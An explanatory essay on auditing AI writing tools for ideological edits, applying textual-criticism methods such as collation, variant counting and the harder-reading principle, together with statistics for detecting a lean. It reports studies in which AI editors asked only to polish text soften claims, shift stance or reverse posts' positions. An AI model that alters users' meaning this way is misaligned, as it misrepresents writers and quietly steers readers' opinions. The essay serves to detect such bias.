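# Detecting Ideological Edits in AI Rewrites with the Methods of Textual Criticism

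## Copying by hand and rewriting by machine

Textual criticism is the study of how texts change as people copy them. It goes back to the libraries of ancient Alexandria and Pergamon, and its best-known subjects are works such as the New Testament, which survive only in copies that differ from one another. AI writing tools now also produce altered copies of texts, on a far larger scale, and some of the changes concern disputed matters. Anyone checking whether such a tool tilts the texts it edits faces a problem that textual critics have worked on for centuries.

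Suppose a resident writes on a neighbourhood website, "The city should of closed the coal plant years ago, because it is poisoning people who live nearby." She asks an AI tool to improve the sentence, and it returns, "The city should have closed the coal plant years ago, because it may be affecting nearby residents." The versions differ in three places. "Should have" corrects her grammar. "Nearby residents" shortens "people who live nearby" by two words without changing the meaning. "May be affecting" replaces "is poisoning", which makes her claim less certain and leaves out what the plant does to people. She wanted only better prose, and if she skims the result, she may not notice that her claim is weaker.

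### What the tools do and what their users see

AI editors of this sort run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text on instruction. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve and summarise content on Mac*, the guide for the current macOS 27, lists the usual functions. The tools can rewrite a passage, make it friendlier, more professional or more concise, proofread it, or reduce it to a summary or key points. Other systems rewrite whole articles.

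Even a light polish can change the content. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), researchers asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to "polish this before I send it". The model changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which removed both the insult and any mention of a person causing the incident. Narrower instructions do not reliably prevent such changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models altered the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar edits.

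How much of this a user sees depends on the function. Apple's earlier guide to the same tools explains that Proofread underlines all its changes and gives a reason for each, while Rewrite puts a new version inline, with a button for switching back to the original. To find what Rewrite changed, the user has to switch between the versions and compare them by eye. Microsoft's *Rewrite text with Copilot in Word* similarly has the user choose among whole replacement passages, then replace the old text, insert the new text below it or ask for another version. Some tools now show more. *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) announced that Microsoft's assistant could record its edits word by word as tracked changes, at first for users of a test version on Windows. Microsoft aimed the feature at lawyers, finance staff and compliance officers, who need an audit trail.

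Writers may not read a change even when it is visible. In the user study for *TreeWriter* (2026), an experimental editor for long documents, many participants said they often accepted AI suggestions without close inspection, although the program asked them to confirm each one. One participant, using the simpler comparison editor, asked whether they could use an external diff tool, which lists the differences between two files.

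The largest body of evidence on whether writers accept AI text comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political propositions. A model then wrote its own version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or finished paragraph, and the researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinions. Writers edited it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, the researchers added pop-up warnings, such as one that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but these had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred.

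These figures need careful interpretation because writers may have read the paragraphs they left unedited, and in about half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own words had. A general warning also doesn't identify the altered phrase for the writer. Still, readers who rated both versions formed different impressions of the same writers, so a writer's approval is poor evidence that the meaning has survived, and someone has to compare the texts to check.

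### What textual critics do

Before printing, people copied texts by hand, and the copies came to differ. More than 5,000 copies of the New Testament exist today and, as Farnes notes in *Simply Come Copying*, no two match exactly. Textual critics use a few terms to describe these differences. The *exemplar* is the text that a copyist worked from. A *witness*, a metaphor from the law courts, is any surviving copy or version. A *reading* is the wording of a witness at a given place. A *variant* is either a place where two versions differ or one of the differing readings. *Collation* means aligning the versions and listing every variant.

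These terms apply directly to the coal plant example. The resident's draft is the exemplar, and the tool's output is a witness. "Is poisoning" and "may be affecting" are the two readings at one variant, and the list of three differences was a small collation.

Critics also sort changes by form. In the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (ed. Philipp Roelli, 2020), Aidan Conti uses four classes that go back to the Roman teacher Quintilian. A copyist can add to the exemplar's text, omit part of it, move part of it, or substitute one thing for another. All three changes to the resident's sentence are substitutions. The classes describe how the text changed but don't explain why.

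Conti also prefers the term "secondary readings" to "errors". A secondary reading is one that entered the text during copying, whether or not it is an improvement. His example is the *Legenda aurea*, a medieval collection of saints' lives, which dates the Saracen invasion of Sicily to 331, some five centuries too early. The author seems to have written the wrong date, taking it from a source. Later copies that read 831 correct the date but depart from that original text. An AI tool that silently corrects a false statement in a draft also introduces a secondary reading. The writer may welcome the correction, but it still belongs in the collation with the other changes.

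Kapitan (2025), in *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma*, contrasts two aims of textual criticism. For the German philologist Paul Maas, the task was to produce a text as close as possible to the original. Other scholars study transmission for its own sake, because they can learn from the alterations about the people who made them. Kurt Ruh, whom Kapitan quotes, was concerned with works that others later expanded, shortened, put into verse or purged of obscene or heretical passages. An auditor of an AI editor shares this second aim, since the auditor already has the original and is studying the editor that changed it.

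The comparison between scribe and machine is imperfect because a scribe's ordinary job was to reproduce a text, while the user of an AI editor asks for changes. But some medieval scribes also changed what they copied. According to the *Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum*, an online dictionary of the field, copyists usually treated the wording of Virgil with great respect, but a doctor copying a medical treatise for his own use might replace its terms, cut it or add to it. AI rewriting is more like the doctor's copying. Deep rewriting also limits the use of collation. In Roelli's handbook, Caroline Macé describes the Greek *Physiologus*, an early book of animal lore, whose later prose versions differ so much from the oldest one that an editor cannot use them to establish its text. An AI summary that shares hardly a phrase with its source is similarly hard to collate, because there is little left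 to align.

### Lost and surviving exemplars

The main difference between the two settings is that a textual critic usually lacks the exemplar, the text the scribe copied from. The critic must infer what it said before claiming that the scribe changed something, and this inference tends to be circular. To judge which of two readings came first, the critic needs to know the author's habits and period, but much of that knowledge comes from the text itself. Roelli compares the process to a spiral because understanding improves with each turn, but he adds that it is hard to program in full.

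One common shortcut is to study singular readings, those that occur in only one witness. James Royse used them in a major study of six early New Testament papyri, assuming that a reading found nowhere else probably originated with the scribe. But the scribe may have faithfully copied it from an exemplar that is now lost. Farnes (2018) tested the method in *Scribal Habits in Selected New Testament Manuscripts, Including those with Surviving Exemplars*. He identified 22 New Testament manuscripts whose exemplars still exist, examined several of the pairs, and compared the method's results with what the scribes had actually done. Its accuracy ranged from 40% to 93%. A critic who has only the copy can therefore misjudge its scribe badly, and cannot determine the size of the error from the copy alone.

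When the exemplar survives, identifying a scribe's changes is mostly a matter of comparing and counting. In the sixteenth century Camillus Venetus copied a tenth-century manuscript of the Gospel of John with commentary. Farnes compared more than 4,000 words of the two and found that Venetus had added one word and omitted seven, with 2.22 variants of all kinds per thousand words. Editors have traditionally excluded such copies because, as the *Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum* explains, copies of a surviving manuscript contribute nothing to restoring the original. In Logos' *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits*, Farnes remarks that earlier scholars looked for direct copies in order to ignore them and that his motive is the opposite. These excluded copies are the closest historical parallel for the study of AI editors.

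An auditor of an AI tool is in a better position than even Farnes, who could not have a scribe copy the same text again. The auditor usually has the draft and the output, and can also rerun the tool on the same draft a hundred times, on a draft that argues the other side, or under different instructions.

The advantage has limits. A single rewrite is weak evidence, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. A company may also replace the model, so an auditor who repeats the test a month later may be testing a different one. Many tools also work under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and the user usually does not see. And when an AI-edited text is published without its draft, the auditor has to guess what the original said, as a textual critic does when the exemplar is lost.

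### Ideological edits and four claims about them

An ideological edit changes a text's stance, framing or emphasis on a contested matter. Replacing "is poisoning" with "may be affecting" fits this definition, while correcting "should of" to "should have" does not. An omission can also fit, because a summary that drops one side's best argument changes the emphasis even if every remaining word is the author's.

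The term implies no intention. A manuscript of Petronius, the Roman novelist, reads "Sathana", Satan, where the text should have "Athana", a form of the name of the goddess Athena. The *Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum* classes this as a kind of change that is generally not deliberate. The copyist lived in a Christian world and wrote the name that was familiar there. A language model could make a similar change because it has absorbed the habits of its training text, without anyone having planned it.

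An auditor can make four claims about a tool, each harder to support than the one before: that the text changed, that the changes lean one way, that the tool or its instructions caused the lean, and that someone intended it.

Collating a single version with its exemplar is enough to show that the text changed. If the exemplar is lost, we can only infer that it changed.

A single pair of original and rewrite cannot show that a tool favors one side. The tool that softened the resident's complaint might also turn "closing the plant will kill this town" into "closing the plant may affect the town", in which case it softens both sides and favors neither. The auditor needs many texts from both sides and a count of how many changes favor each. Experimenters can arrange this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study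 finds*, report that models shifted posts on contested topics even when instructed to keep the meaning. A textual critic has only the texts a scribe happened to copy, and scholars still dispute how much, if at all, doctrine motivated scribes.

The ability to rerun the tool matters most for establishing the cause of a change. A change in a manuscript may come from the scribe, an earlier copyist, a reader who wrote in the margin or the patron who paid for the book. The two scribes who produced the ninth-century Codex Sangermanensis had quite different spelling habits, yet both usually followed the same corrector of their exemplar and ignored the corrections in its margins. Farnes concludes that a patron had probably instructed them, which is plausible but cannot be tested.

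Wachter and colleagues were able to run the equivalent test. They recreated "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X in which the AI model Grok comments on users' posts, and found it more supportive of posts on one side of the abortion debate. They then removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line. This is strong evidence that the line caused the imbalance in the recreated system, but it applies to X's own feature only to the extent that the copy resembles it.

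Such experiments cannot show what anyone intended. The line in question was an instruction for Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". It mentions neither abortion nor a side, and whoever wrote it may not have foreseen its effect on that topic. To show intention, an auditor would need evidence from outside the edited texts, such as internal messages, testimony, or an instruction that states the desired conclusion. Such evidence seldom exists for a scribe who died a thousand years ago.

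Nobody has yet tried the complete philological method on an AI editor. It would combine collation and the counting of one-sided changes with the harder-reading principle and the tracing of shared errors. The harder-reading principle holds that the more difficult of two plausible readings is probably the older, while shared errors reveal when several copies descend from a common source. Without such a test, the case for using these tools on AI rests partly on analogy with scribes, which may hold better for some tools than for others. Collation works on any two texts that share enough wording to align, whoever or whatever produced them. The harder-reading principle depends on copyists' tendency to simplify, and only experiments can settle whether language models share that tendency.

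## Comparing two versions and counting one-sided changes

The resident's sentence about the coal plant was easy to collate because it has eighteen words and the tool changed it in three places. An audit may cover thousands of rewrites, so the auditor needs a procedure that software can run and other people can repeat. After listing the variants, the auditor counts those that favor each side to see whether the changes lean one way more than chance would explain.

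### From two texts to a list of variants

Textual critics who collate by computer usually work in five stages: tokenisation, normalisation, alignment, analysis and visualisation. They call this the Gothenburg model, after the city where a workshop defined it in 2009. The collation program CollateX follows this model. Its lead developer co-wrote *Visualizing textual collation* (Birnbaum and Haentjens Dekker, 2024), a guide to the subject that uses a sentence from the six British editions of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as its example.

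Tokenisation divides each text into units, usually words. In Roelli's handbook, Tara Andrews notes that a unit can also be a set phrase such as "et cetera" or part of a word.

In normalisation, the program makes a simplified copy of each unit and compares the copies instead of the originals. It might convert everything to lower case, or turn both "forty-two" and "XLII" into 42. The original wording stays in the file. Andrews warns that an editor who normalises earlier, while transcribing the manuscript, can never recover the lost differences. Likewise, if an auditor of AI rewrites strips out punctuation before saving the texts, a change from *experts* to *"experts"* disappears, even though the quotation marks cast doubt on their expertise.

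Alignment matches corresponding units, here words, across versions. Darwin wrote of "quite unknown, or dimly seen laws" in 1859 and of "unknown, or but dimly understood laws" in 1869. In a table with a row for each edition and a column for each set of corresponding words, the full sentence containing this phrase fills nineteen columns. All six editions agree in fourteen of them. In three, one word replaces another, as "understood" replaces "seen". In the other two, some editions have a word where the rest have a gap, because Darwin dropped "quite" and added "but" in 1869.

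The Python version of CollateX that Birnbaum and Haentjens Dekker describe recognises only exact matches at this stage. It can still pair "seen" with "understood" if the words on either side match. *Advanced normalization*, a set of notes on the program, calls this a forced match. If one text reads A B C and the other A D C, B and D must correspond. The inference fails when a word is also missing nearby, because the program can't determine which of the leftover words belong together. The analysis stage handles such cases by looking for the nearest match in spelling or leaving the decision to a scholar. The visualisation stage then outputs the result as a table or in another form.

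Repeated and moved words complicate the comparison even when most of the wording survives. "Of" occurs twice in Darwin's sentence, and a program has to match each one to the correct "of" in the other version. Elsewhere Darwin changed "will be hereafter briefly mentioned" to "will hereafter be briefly mentioned". A simple comparison program reports a moved word as one deletion and one addition, so an auditor who counts both counts one change twice.

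Auditors avoid a difficulty that critics face in aligning three or more texts at once. An algorithm more than fifty years old provably finds the best alignment of two texts under a given scoring rule, but nobody knows a practical method with that guarantee for three or more. CollateX adds the witnesses one at a time, and the result can depend on the order. An auditor with a hundred rewrites of one draft can align each rewrite with the draft separately, because the draft is known to be their source.

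Researchers in natural language processing use a similar procedure to study how people revise their own writing. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys this work and describes three steps. Segmentation splits both versions into paragraphs or sentences, version alignment matches each unit with its counterpart, and differencing extracts the edits within each matched pair. Working from large units to small ones suits long documents. But if the software matches a sentence with the wrong counterpart, it will list edits that nobody made, and these will carry into every later label and count.

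### Omissions and additions

Gaps in an alignment are variants too, and they are easy to overlook because a missing sentence leaves no trace in the rewrite. They are also common. The test portion of *Re3* (2024), a dataset of revised documents, contains 5,045 pairs of an old sentence and its revision, and 3,891 sentences that the writer added or deleted outright. An audit of only the matched sentences would miss 44% of these changes.

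Even a short omission can matter a great deal. Turnbull (2025), in *Scientific tools are tracing the evolution of ancient biblical manuscripts*, gives the example of the first verse of Mark's Gospel, where most manuscripts call Jesus "the Son of God" but a few, including an early Arabic translation, lack the phrase. Either some scribes removed it or others added it. An auditor who has the original draft can tell whether an AI rewrite removed or added a phrase.

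The auditor should count a deleted argument as a move towards the other side. But the total number of omissions can mislead, because any tool that shortens texts will omit something. Suppose the drafts hold forty arguments for side A and twenty for side B. A tool that drops ten from each side keeps three quarters of A's arguments but only half of B's. The auditor therefore needs to list the arguments in the drafts first and then check which ones survive. Farnes reports a scribe's variants per thousand words for the same reason.

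### When the wording no longer aligns

Suppose the tool had instead paraphrased the resident's complaint as "Nearby residents have raised concerns about the coal plant for years, and many people feel the city was slow to act." The longest sequence of words that both versions contain in the same order is "the", "coal", "plant", "years", "people". Only the first three are real matches. In the draft, "years" refers to how long ago the city should have closed the plant, but in the rewrite it is how long residents have complained. Similarly, "people" refers to those being poisoned in the draft and to those with an opinion about the city in the rewrite. A program that relies on these matches will produce a table that looks orderly but pairs unrelated words.

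Lan and colleagues also report that methods that compare strings of characters miss paraphrases and moved text. Newer methods align passages by meaning. For an audit, the most useful unit to compare is often the claim. The resident made two claims, that the plant is poisoning people nearby and that the city should have closed it years ago. The rewrite turns the first into a report that residents have "concerns" and the second into a feeling that "many people" have about the city's pace. Both changes weaken her case against the plant, and neither shows up in a word-by-word comparison.

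Translations are a hard test of alignment by meaning, since a text and its translation may not share a single word. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, took 452 texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Mishnaic Hebrew and Tibetan that human editors had aligned with English translations in 9,833 pieces. He removed the boundaries between the English pieces and had seven systems work out which English belonged to which piece of the source. Four systems matched whole sentences using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and the best of them recovered at most 77% of the human alignments. Three workflows built on a large language model recovered 93–94%. Part of the gap arose because a system that links only whole sentences cannot match a piece that ends mid-sentence.

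Longer texts made the task harder. On ten long discourses that still contained the translators' notes, a single request to the model recovered 71%, which rose to 93% when Metzger split the same texts into chunks. An auditor of long articles should therefore align them section by section. Metzger also required each system to copy the English exactly and answer in a fixed format, and the single request produced valid output for 437 of the 452 texts. A text search can catch copying errors by checking that every phrase the model quotes occurs in the version it is supposed to come from.

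People can reasonably disagree about how to align claims. A panel of three language models reviewed the mismatches in Metzger's study and rated most of them as defensible alternatives to the human alignment. AI rewrites may leave even more room for disagreement, because an AI editor may drop or add claims, whereas translators generally try to carry over everything in the source. One auditor may say the tool softened the resident's poisoning claim, while another may say it deleted that claim and added a new one about concerns, which makes two changes instead of one. Either way of counting can work, but the auditor has to choose one before seeing the totals and apply it to both sides.

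### Deciding what each change does

Most entries in a collation have no bearing on any dispute, so an auditor has to sort them. Quintilian's four classes are still in use, for instance in *Stemma* (2026), which adapts manuscript genealogy to tracing the origins of language models, but an audit also needs to record the effect of each change. Lan and colleagues describe a common scheme that separates surface edits, such as corrections of grammar and formatting, from edits that change the meaning, such as adding information or correcting a fact. This distinction is a helpful start, but the finer categories in this literature are based on the writer's intention, which an auditor can't determine from a rewrite. It is safer to ask only whether a change makes the text more favorable to A, more favorable to B, or neither.

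Labelling by hand is slow, and a manuscript tradition can contain many thousands of changes, so textual critics have begun to give some of the work to language models. Robert Turnbull of the University of Melbourne developed Rdgai, a program that classifies the differences between manuscript readings, because he needed these classifications for his statistical work on manuscript family trees. The case for Rdgai is that treating all changes alike can obscure the informative ones, since scribes may make the same spelling change many times independently, while a large change to the content may have happened only once.

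The scholar using Rdgai defines the categories and labels some changes by hand, and a language model labels the rest. Before that, Rdgai tests the model on the hand-labelled changes. By default, it puts half of them in the model's instructions as examples and compares the model's labels for the other half with the scholar's. The test report gives the accuracy, a table of the categories the model confused with each other, and the model's justification for each label. According to Rdgai's *Validation* guide, users should repeat this test on every document, because accuracy depends on the text, the categories and the model. Rdgai marks the model's labels in the file so that readers can distinguish them from the scholar's.

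An auditor could use the same procedure with categories for stance. The table of confusions would matter more than the overall accuracy. If the labeller gets the direction wrong in 10% of cases, at random, a true split of 69% to 31% would appear as about 65% to 35%, so random errors make a lean look smaller than it is. But a labeller that mistakes moves towards B for moves towards A more often than the reverse can produce a lean where none exists. A labeller who regards "undocumented immigrant" as the neutral term may call a change from "illegal immigrant" purely stylistic, while another would call it a move to the left. It therefore helps to have people from both sides label a sample, and not to rely solely on the model under audit to label its own edits.

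The labeller should also not know which version is the original. Someone who expects an AI tool to favor A will tend to resolve doubtful cases that way, and someone who trusts the tool may accept its changes as improvements. The auditor can prevent this by presenting the two readings in random order and asking which is more favorable to A. The auditor looks up which reading is the original only after the labeller has answered, then works out the direction of the change. Random order also protects against a human or machine labeller's tendency to pick whichever version is shown first.

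An error such as "should of" can show labellers which version is the human draft, so such errors should be corrected in the labellers' copies of both versions. Polished AI prose may also be recognisable, and showing short passages instead of whole texts gives labellers fewer clues. The auditor can test how well the origin is hidden by asking labellers to guess which version is the machine's. If they are right much more than half the time, the labels are less trustworthy.

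An audit should keep the full collation available, even though it counts only some of the changes. Birnbaum and Haentjens Dekker criticize printed editions for notes that usually list only the variants the editor considers significant. A reader who would have judged differently has no way to check the editor's choices. An audit that published only its most striking examples would have the same fault.

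### Testing for a direction

In an invented example, an auditor collates a large set of rewrites and finds 1,500 changes, of which 120 move the stance of the text, 78 towards side A and 42 towards side B. If the tool were unbiased, each of these 120 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the auditor would expect about 60 in each direction. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(120 × ½ × ½), or 5.48. The observed 78 is 18 above the expected 60, which gives a z-score of 18 ÷ 5.48, or 3.29. An unbiased tool would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in a thousand audits.

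Reporting the size of the lean is also useful. Here 65% of the stance-moving changes favor A, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 74%. The 1,380 changes that favor neither side don't enter the test, but readers should know about them, because they show that stance-moving changes make up 8% of the tool's changes.

The calculation treats the 120 changes as independent, but they probably aren't. If the tool softens one angry post, it may soften five phrases in it, all in the same direction. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of changes per text and *r* is the correlation between changes in the same text. With five changes per text and a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles. The standard deviation rises to 7.75 and z falls to 2.32, a result that chance would produce in about one audit in fifty. The evidence for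 a lean is then much weaker. To avoid estimating the correlation, an auditor can draw whole texts at random from the sample, with replacement, several thousand times and recount the changes each time to see how much the total varies.

Even a large z-score can mislead if the drafts all come from one side. Suppose the 120 changes divide like this:

| Drafts | Changes towards A | Changes towards B |
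|---|---|---|
| Arguing for A | 20 | 30 |
| Arguing for B | 58 | 12 |
| All drafts | 78 | 42 |

Testing only the drafts for B would have shown 83% of changes favoring A, while testing only the drafts for A would have shown 60% favoring B, suggesting the opposite bias. The tool weakens both sides' arguments, but B's more. The overall figure of 65% favoring A gives extra weight to the drafts for B, because the tool made more changes in them. Weighting both sets equally lowers the figure to 61%. The two sets should also be similar in length and tone, or the tool may be reacting to the angrier drafts.

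An even split is to be expected only from a tool with no lean, and an auditor may also want to know whether a human editor would have done the same. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models' revisions of student essays with the human writers' own revisions of the same first drafts. Similarly, textual critics judge a suspicious reading against the scribe's habits elsewhere.

### Net shift and compression

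Counting treats every change as equal, so replacing "is" with "may be" counts as much as deleting the main argument. An auditor can instead score the text for stance before and after rewriting and measure the difference. This reflects the size of the change and needs no alignment, so it works even on free paraphrase. But the score doesn't identify which words caused the shift, so the auditor has to go back to the collation to find them.

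Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the full paper on the Grok experiment by Wachter and her coauthors, use a scale on which 0 means against and 1 means in favor, and estimate the average shift with a regression. The basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose posts for A score 0.80 on average before rewriting and 0.78 afterwards, a movement of −0.02. Posts against A start at 0.20 and end at 0.30, a movement of +0.10. The net shift is the average of the two movements:

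(−0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.04

The gap between the two groups was 0.60 and is now 0.48. It has closed by 0.12, which is 0.06 for each side, and this is the compression:

(0.10 − (−0.02)) / 2 = 0.06

Each group's movement combines the net shift (0.04) and the compression (0.06). Posts against A moved up by 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, while posts for A moved down by 0.02, because 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. A tool with the same compression but no net shift would have moved each group 0.06 towards the middle. Users might well object to that too, but it would favor neither side.

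Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model of how opinions spread also includes a formula that shows where a net shift comes from. Rewriting turns an original opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*, where *v* is the tool's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and *m* is the share of the distance from *v* that remains. In the invented example, *m* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.70, so the tool moves every post a fifth of the way towards a position mildly in favor of A. A post at 0.80 moves only to 0.78, while one at 0.20 moves to 0.30 because it starts further from 0.70.

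The net shift therefore depends on the drafts as well as the tool. It equals (1 − *m*) times the distance between the neutral point and the average draft. With drafts that average 0.50, this is 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.04. If the drafts had averaged 0.70, the same tool would have shown no net shift. So the auditor needs drafts from both sides that are about equally far from the middle. Alternatively, the auditor can estimate the neutral point itself, which doesn't depend on the mix of drafts as long as the straight-line formula fits.

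If an auditor picks posts because a program rated them as extreme, some of those ratings will have been too extreme by chance. After any rewording, even one that only swaps synonyms, the new ratings will on average be closer to the middle, which looks like compression. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by using human stance labels to select the posts, or by also scoring a second set of rewrites in which people reworded the posts without changing their stance.

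The auditor must also decide how to treat rewrites that reverse a post's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude them from their main analysis, reasoning that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts them, and repeat the analysis with them included. Reversals can be very one-sided. When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna rewrote posts about feminism, 18.8% of those that the researchers' classifier had rated as against it were rated as in favor after the rewrite, while 0.92% went the other way. Excluding reversals removes the largest shifts from the average, so an audit should report them separately.

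### Repeated runs and many tests

If a tool weakens "is poisoning" in 90 out of 100 runs on the same draft, it does so reliably, but a change that appears only once may be an accident of that run. The wording of the request also matters, so Tsirtsis and colleagues used three versions of each request, such as "improve" and "make more engaging", and collected five responses to each, giving fifteen rewrites per post.

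The auditor still learns about only one post from those fifteen rewrites. An auditor who wants to know how a tool treats posts in general usually learns more by adding drafts than by adding runs. Suppose the true shift varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 0.10, and runs on the same draft vary around it by the same amount. With 250 rewrites, running 50 drafts five times each estimates the average shift with a standard error of 0.015, while running 250 drafts once each gives 0.009. Treating the five runs of each draft as five separate texts would make the first design look as precise as the second, which is the same mistake as ignoring clusters in the count.

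Testing many tools on many topics also produces false positives. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied nine models on fourteen sets of posts and arguments, which makes 126 combinations. If an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level and no model had any lean, about six combinations would still appear biased by chance. A report that presented only those six would seem to offer strong evidence of bias.

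The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 126 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.04% of the time, which requires a z-score of about 3.54. The invented audit's highest score, 3.29, falls short of this, although it would be convincing if it came from the only test planned. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports, which suits a broad survey meant to find topics worth a closer look.

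The auditor of an AI tool can also check a suspicious result on new text. After testing all 126 combinations, the auditor might select the ten with the largest leans, collect new drafts from both sides for each, and run the tool again. The Bonferroni correction then covers only ten tests, which lowers the threshold to a z-score of about 2.81.

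## The harder-reading principle

An auditor has to know which version came first to say which side a change favors. Textual critics usually lack the text a scribe copied from, so they have developed rules to infer the order from the readings themselves. Under the best-known rule, the harder-reading principle (*lectio difficilior potior*), the more difficult of two plausible readings is probably older, because copyists tended to simplify.

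Tov's *Criteria for Evaluating Textual Readings* (1982) gives an example from the creation story. In the Masoretic Text, the traditional Hebrew text of the Bible, Genesis 2:2 has God finishing his work "on the seventh day". The Samaritan version and the ancient Greek translation have "on the sixth day". The seventh day is the day of rest, so "seventh" could imply that God worked on it. A copyist who noticed this had a reason to change "seventh" to "sixth", but it is hard to see why anyone would make the opposite change. By the harder-reading principle, "seventh" is the older reading.

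### From Erasmus to Griesbach

The Dutch humanist Erasmus applied the principle in the notes to his edition of the New Testament, first published in 1516. He never listed his rules, so scholars have to gather them from his comments on particular passages, as Krans (2006) explains in *Beyond What Is Written*. Bentley (1978), in *Erasmus, Jean Le Clerc, and the Principle of the Harder Reading*, quotes a comment that Erasmus added in 1519. Erasmus wrote that when ancient writers report different readings, the one that seems more absurd at first sight is usually *suspectior* to him, because a careless or poorly educated reader probably took offence at the apparent absurdity and changed the text.

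*Suspectior* normally means "more suspect", the opposite of what Erasmus's argument requires. Jean Le Clerc, who edited Erasmus's works in the early eighteenth century, proposed *verior*, "truer", instead. But Bentley cites a precedent in the Roman writer Vitruvius for a rarer sense of *suspectior*, apparently "looked up to". If Erasmus meant that, *suspectior* is correct, and Le Clerc wanted to replace a hard reading with an easy one in the sentence where Erasmus warned about such changes.

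Le Clerc was the first to state the principle clearly, in 1697. The University of Helsinki's *Lectio difficilior, lectio potior* quotes him as saying that if several readings are otherwise equal but one is more obscure, the obscure one is probably true and the clearer ones are explanations of it. In 1725 the German scholar Johann Albrecht Bengel shortened the rule to four Latin words, *proclivi scriptioni praestat ardua*, which the website Bible Research translates as "before the easy reading, stands the difficult".

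Johann Jakob Griesbach, another German editor, divided difficulty into several kinds in 1796. He preferred readings that were more obscure, harsher in style or more unusual in wording. He had separate rules for suspecting readings that encouraged piety or supported orthodox teaching better than the alternatives. In Genesis 2:2 the two kinds of rule agree, since the reading "sixth" is both easier and more pious. They can conflict when a copyist damages the grammar of a sentence while correcting its doctrine.

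### The reasoning as a ratio

The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Principles of Philological Method* justifies the principle on the grounds that human psychology and work habits make scribes more likely to change something unfamiliar into something familiar than the reverse.

Suppose copyists turn hard readings into easy ones 8 times in 100 and easy readings into hard ones once in 100. A critic finds one manuscript with a hard reading and another with an easy one, and has no other reason to prefer either. If the hard reading came first, the chance that a copyist produced the easy one from it is 8%. If the easy reading came first, the chance of the opposite change is 1%. The odds are therefore 8 to 1 that the hard reading is older, which is a probability of 89%. In general:

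odds that the harder reading is older = prior odds × (rate of hard-to-easy changes ÷ rate of easy-to-hard changes)

The prior odds cover everything the critic knows apart from this habit of copyists, such as the quality of the manuscripts and the author's usual style. If the hard reading is so unlike the author that the critic would otherwise consider it a tenth as likely as the easy one, the final odds for the hard reading are 8 to 10, and the easy reading is slightly more probable. Le Clerc's condition that the readings be otherwise equal means that the prior odds are 1 to 1.

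The rates of 8 and 1 in 100 are invented, and nobody appears to have published the real ones. They could be measured from Farnes's manuscripts with surviving exemplars. Raters would judge the difficulty of both readings in each pair without knowing which was the original, and researchers would then count the changes from harder to easier and from easier to harder. They would also need to count the hard and easy readings in the exemplar, because even a scribe who strongly prefers simplicity has few chances to simplify a text that is already almost entirely easy.

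### Hard readings that are only mistakes

This reasoning works for copyists who understand the text and try to make it clearer. A copyist who misreads a letter or skips a word usually makes the text harder, and for such errors the ratio may favor the easier reading.

Albrektson (2007), in *Masoretic or Mixed*, discusses a clear case in Isaiah 14:4, which opens a taunt against the king of Babylon. The Masoretic Text has *madhebah*, a word nobody can explain. Scholars long ago proposed *marhebah*, "insolence", because scribes easily confused the Hebrew letters for *d* and *r*. An Isaiah scroll found at Qumran, near the Dead Sea, later confirmed the proposal. A critic who applied the harder-reading principle mechanically would have kept the meaningless word.

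Erasmus seems to have made a similar mistake. In a note on Luke 6, he defended a harder reading by supposing that a half-educated person had disliked it and changed it. Bentley thinks Erasmus was probably wrong. The easier reading repeats a pattern from a few verses earlier, and the harder one looks like an unconscious slip.

Tov answers that the principle doesn't apply to readings that arose from scribal error. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the rule much less useful, because the critic must first decide whether the hard reading is an error, and that is often the point in dispute. For example, most scholars think a difficult phrase in Jeremiah 23:33 arose when a scribe divided the words wrongly, but others defend it as original.

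The rule can also be abused. Albrektson's essay *Difficilior lectio probabilior* (1981, reprinted 2010) criticised its use in Old Testament studies. According to Martone's 2011 review of the collection that reprints it, biblical scholars had made the principle an all-purpose defence of the Masoretic Text, even where that text was hopelessly corrupt. Garbled passages are always difficult, so a critic who considers nothing else can use the rule to justify almost any mistake.

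The classicist Martin West guarded against this in 1973 by distinguishing between "a more difficult reading and a more unlikely reading", a caution that Battezzato, Graziosi and Haubold (2025) repeat in *Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology*. "On the seventh day" is difficult but intelligible, while *madhebah* makes no sense. In the formula, an implausible reading has prior odds too low for an 8-to-1 ratio to overcome.

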